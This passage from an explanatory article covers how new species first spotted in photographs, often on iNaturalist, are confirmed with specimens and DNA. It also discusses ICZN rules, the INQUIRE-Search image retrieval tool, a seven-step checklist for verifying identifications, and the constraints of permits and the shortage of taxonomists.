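*Declaration 45* of the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature (ICZN) allows authors to name an animal without a preserved specimen but discourages it unless there are special circumstances. It recommends that authors explain why they have no specimen, how they tried to get one, and why the name can't wait. It also recommends that they consult specialists and publish as many images, measurements and DNA sequences as possible. A name still stands if its authors ignore these recommendations. The commissioners voted 21 to 3 that the declaration only clarified the ICZN's Code, but that vote did not address whether naming species from photos is a good idea.

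Frank-Thorsten Krell, who had signed the paper by Amorim and colleagues, chaired the committee behind the declaration. He and Marshall then wrote a history of the dispute, *New Species Described From Photographs* (2017). They agreed that photo types comply with the Code and are occasionally justified, and predicted that such types would remain rare.

The same expectation seems right for photos that software picks out. Marshall used a macro lens and a flash, and both he and his co-author are fly specialists. Most phone photos and camera-trap images show far less detail.

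### From a photo to a specimen

A new species first noticed in a photo is usually confirmed with a specimen. On March 2, 2024, Deb Manley was searching for rare plants in Big Bend National Park in Texas when she photographed a tiny, woolly plant she couldn't identify and posted the pictures on iNaturalist. She was a volunteer at the park, according to Mongabay's *From sea slugs to sunflowers* (2026), and the plant is now known as the woolly devil.

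In *Ovicula biradiata, a new genus of Compositae*, Manley, Lichter Marck and colleagues (2025) report that the park authorities reviewed the find and let the team collect a few plants. The photos and first specimens suggested that the plant was related to a yellow-flowered group within the sunflower family. The team compared the plant with every genus in that group, examined its fruits, hairs and pollen under an electron microscope, and sequenced one region of its DNA.

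The closest DNA sequences in a public database matched the plant's by only about 89%. A family tree based on the DNA placed it next to the paperflowers, *Psilostrophe*, but outside that genus. Its flower heads have two or three whitish, petal-like outer florets with maroon lines, while its relatives usually have yellow ones. The microscope and DNA evidence agreed, and in February 2025, less than a year after the first photo, the team published the plant as a new species in a new genus.

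Insect enthusiasts posted photos of the hoverfly *Monoceromyia ndidiae* from the Dominican Republic on iNaturalist, where an entomologist noticed its unusual shape, according to *A new species of hoverflies discovered online thanks to amateur naturalist*, from the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT). None of the specialists who saw the photo could name the fly. An expedition eventually caught one in a light trap in a national park, and laboratory analysis at the University of Lausanne confirmed that it was a new species. Its describers published the name in 2025.

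In 2023, a photographer posted a picture of a katydid, a relative of the grasshoppers, from his home town in Brazil. Researchers thought the insect looked unique and contacted him to arrange to collect one, the Miami Herald reports. He helped them get the specimen, and they described the species in August 2025. The Colombian biologist David Sánchez Gómez photographed an undescribed orchid in 2019, and the specialist Mark Wilson contacted him through iNaturalist, according to the site's *A new orchid species, found through the power of community science* (2025).

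People, not software, noticed all four species. iNaturalist's classifier couldn't have given the right species name for any of them because they hadn't been named yet. At best, it could have placed the hoverfly in its genus and the woolly devil, whose genus was also new, in a broader group such as the sunflower family.

Other recent species descriptions also used iNaturalist, but its role in them is less clear. *Published papers that use iNaturalist data*, a list that forum users maintain, includes the 2026 description of *Paronychia leucochthonicola*, a plant from New Mexico and Colorado. Being listed only means that the author used iNaturalist records, which may have helped to map the plant rather than discover it.

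### Finding more photos like the odd one

It took time for the right entomologist to see the hoverfly's photo, and software could shorten such delays. A novelty detector can flag unfamiliar photos, but most of its alarms are false when undescribed species are rare. A search tool can instead start with a photo that already interests an expert and find similar ones.

The developers of *INQUIRE-Search* used a vision-language model to turn about 300 million iNaturalist images into lists of numbers. When a user types a phrase, the model turns that into a list too, and the software ranks the images by

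similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

where a is the phrase's list and b is the image's list. The score is highest when the two lists have the same pattern of large and small numbers. Ranking takes less than a second. The user can limit the search to a group, place or date, and then checks the top few hundred images by eye.

The developers tried the tool on five ecological questions. For each image checked, it found 3 to 25 times as many useful images as ordinary filters and keywords did. In one test, a reviewer looked for birds with identifiable food in their bills, checking up to 500 images for each of seven foods in summer and in winter.

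| Bird | Useful photos, INQUIRE-Search | Useful photos, keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| American robin | 669 | 105 |
| Red-bellied woodpecker | 395 | 27 |
| American tree sparrow | 188 | 12 |

These counts measure how much more the tool finds but not how much time it saves, because the keyword search often ran out of images before the reviewer reached the limit. For two other birds, both methods found almost nothing. The developers don't know how many useful photos the tool missed, because nobody has checked all 300 million.

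None of the five questions involved undescribed species, but the effort is probably similar. In an earlier study, researchers looked through about 48,000 observations by hand and found 159, about one in 300, that showed rove beetles hunting or being eaten. A gain of 3 to 25 times would raise that rate to between one in 100 and one in 12.

A text search only helps someone who knows what to search for. Once a specialist had recognised the hoverfly as unusual, a search for similar wasp-like flies in the Caribbean might have shown where else it lived and when to set a trap. Small marks are also a problem because the model shrinks each image to 384 pixels across, which would leave the painted lady's eyespot in the earlier example less than three pixels wide.

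### Seven checks, from cheap to expensive

The same checks apply whether a person or a program picks out the photo. The early checks need only the photo and some reading, so it makes sense to do them before planning a field trip.

| Check | Failure it catches | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the photo show the diagnostic feature? | Look-alikes that differ in a hidden part | Ask for another view, or stop at the genus |
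| Is the photo sharp and unedited? | Lost detail, or detail that software invented | Ask for the original file |
| Does the label set include every near relative? | The nearest known name winning by default | Compare the photo with a specialist's guide to the whole genus |
| Is the name current? | An old name that now covers fewer organisms | Look up the latest revision of the group |
| Is the place plausible? | A familiar species from elsewhere displacing a local one | Consider an escaped pet, a garden plant or a real range extension |
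| Did a specialist reach the same name independently? | Two people repeating the app's suggestion | Ask someone who hasn't seen the suggestion |
| Is there a specimen or DNA? | Cryptic species, and mistakes that everyone shares | Treat the name as provisional |

Few records need all seven. The Kraków butterfly is a common species in its normal range, and the second photo shows its small eyespots. That leaves little doubt about the identification, so a specimen would add nothing.

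A possible new species fails the third check because it matches no known relative. The woolly devil didn't even fit any known genus. But a species that biologists named a century ago also fails if nobody has photographed it, so the next step is to compare the find with published descriptions and with type specimens in museums. The owl's discoverers made their mistake at this step, because they relied on what people called *Strix butleri* and not on the type specimen for that name.

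The Ndumo fly did well on the checks that can be made from a photo but failed the last one, which requires a specimen. An animal species can still have a formal name without a specimen, but a plant species can't.

The last check also needs care, because a single gene can mislead and reference databases contain gaps and errors, as with the Quebec hoverflies. The evidence is strongest when DNA and anatomy agree, as they did for the woolly devil.

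### Permits, field trips and too few taxonomists

Getting the specimen is usually the hardest part, because someone has to obtain a permit, travel to the spot, find the organism again and preserve it. The Big Bend team collected its holotype seven weeks after Manley's first photo. The woolly devil is a short-lived spring plant, so a slower permit could have delayed the team by a year.

Some countries prohibit collecting or exporting specimens, and Marshall and Evenhuis say that every taxonomist has run into this. Ceríaco and colleagues worry that naming species from photos would make this worse, because officials could refuse permits on the grounds that a photo is enough.

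Collecting a specimen doesn't always require killing a rare animal, because the ICZN accepts part of an individual as a preserved type if it is enough to identify the species. Amorim and colleagues give the example of the ivory-billed woodpecker, which many people thought extinct until ornithologists reported one from Arkansas in 2005, based on a grainy video. Others later identified the bird in the video as a common pileated woodpecker. Amorim and colleagues note that a few feathers would have been better evidence.

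Researchers can sometimes buy the specimens they need to confirm a new species. In 2016 two researchers recognised a new pygmy grasshopper in a Facebook photo from the Philippines. They traced where the photographer had found it, bought matching insects from an online dealer with stock from the same place, and worked with a local scientist to collect fresh ones. Amorim and colleagues present this as the right way to use a photo.

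The shortage of taxonomists is harder to overcome. Mongabay reports that the California Academy of Sciences described 72 species in 2025, from plants to lizards. If about 6.7 million species remain unnamed, a thousand institutions working at that pace would need 93 years to describe them. Better detectors would add to the backlog of species waiting to be described. In the example with a million photos, 86 real finds remained after an expert had removed most of the false alarms. If each were a different species, describing them all would take the whole Academy more than a year.

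Software may speed up part of that work. *Artificial Intelligence as Catalyst for Biodiversity Understanding*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, suggests using AI to compare specimens with known species and to draft descriptions from photos and notes, with people checking the results. The argument is strongest for countries with many unnamed species and few professional biologists. But the Dominican hoverfly couldn't be confirmed until someone went to the mountains with a light trap, and writing the description faster wouldn't have shortened that delay.
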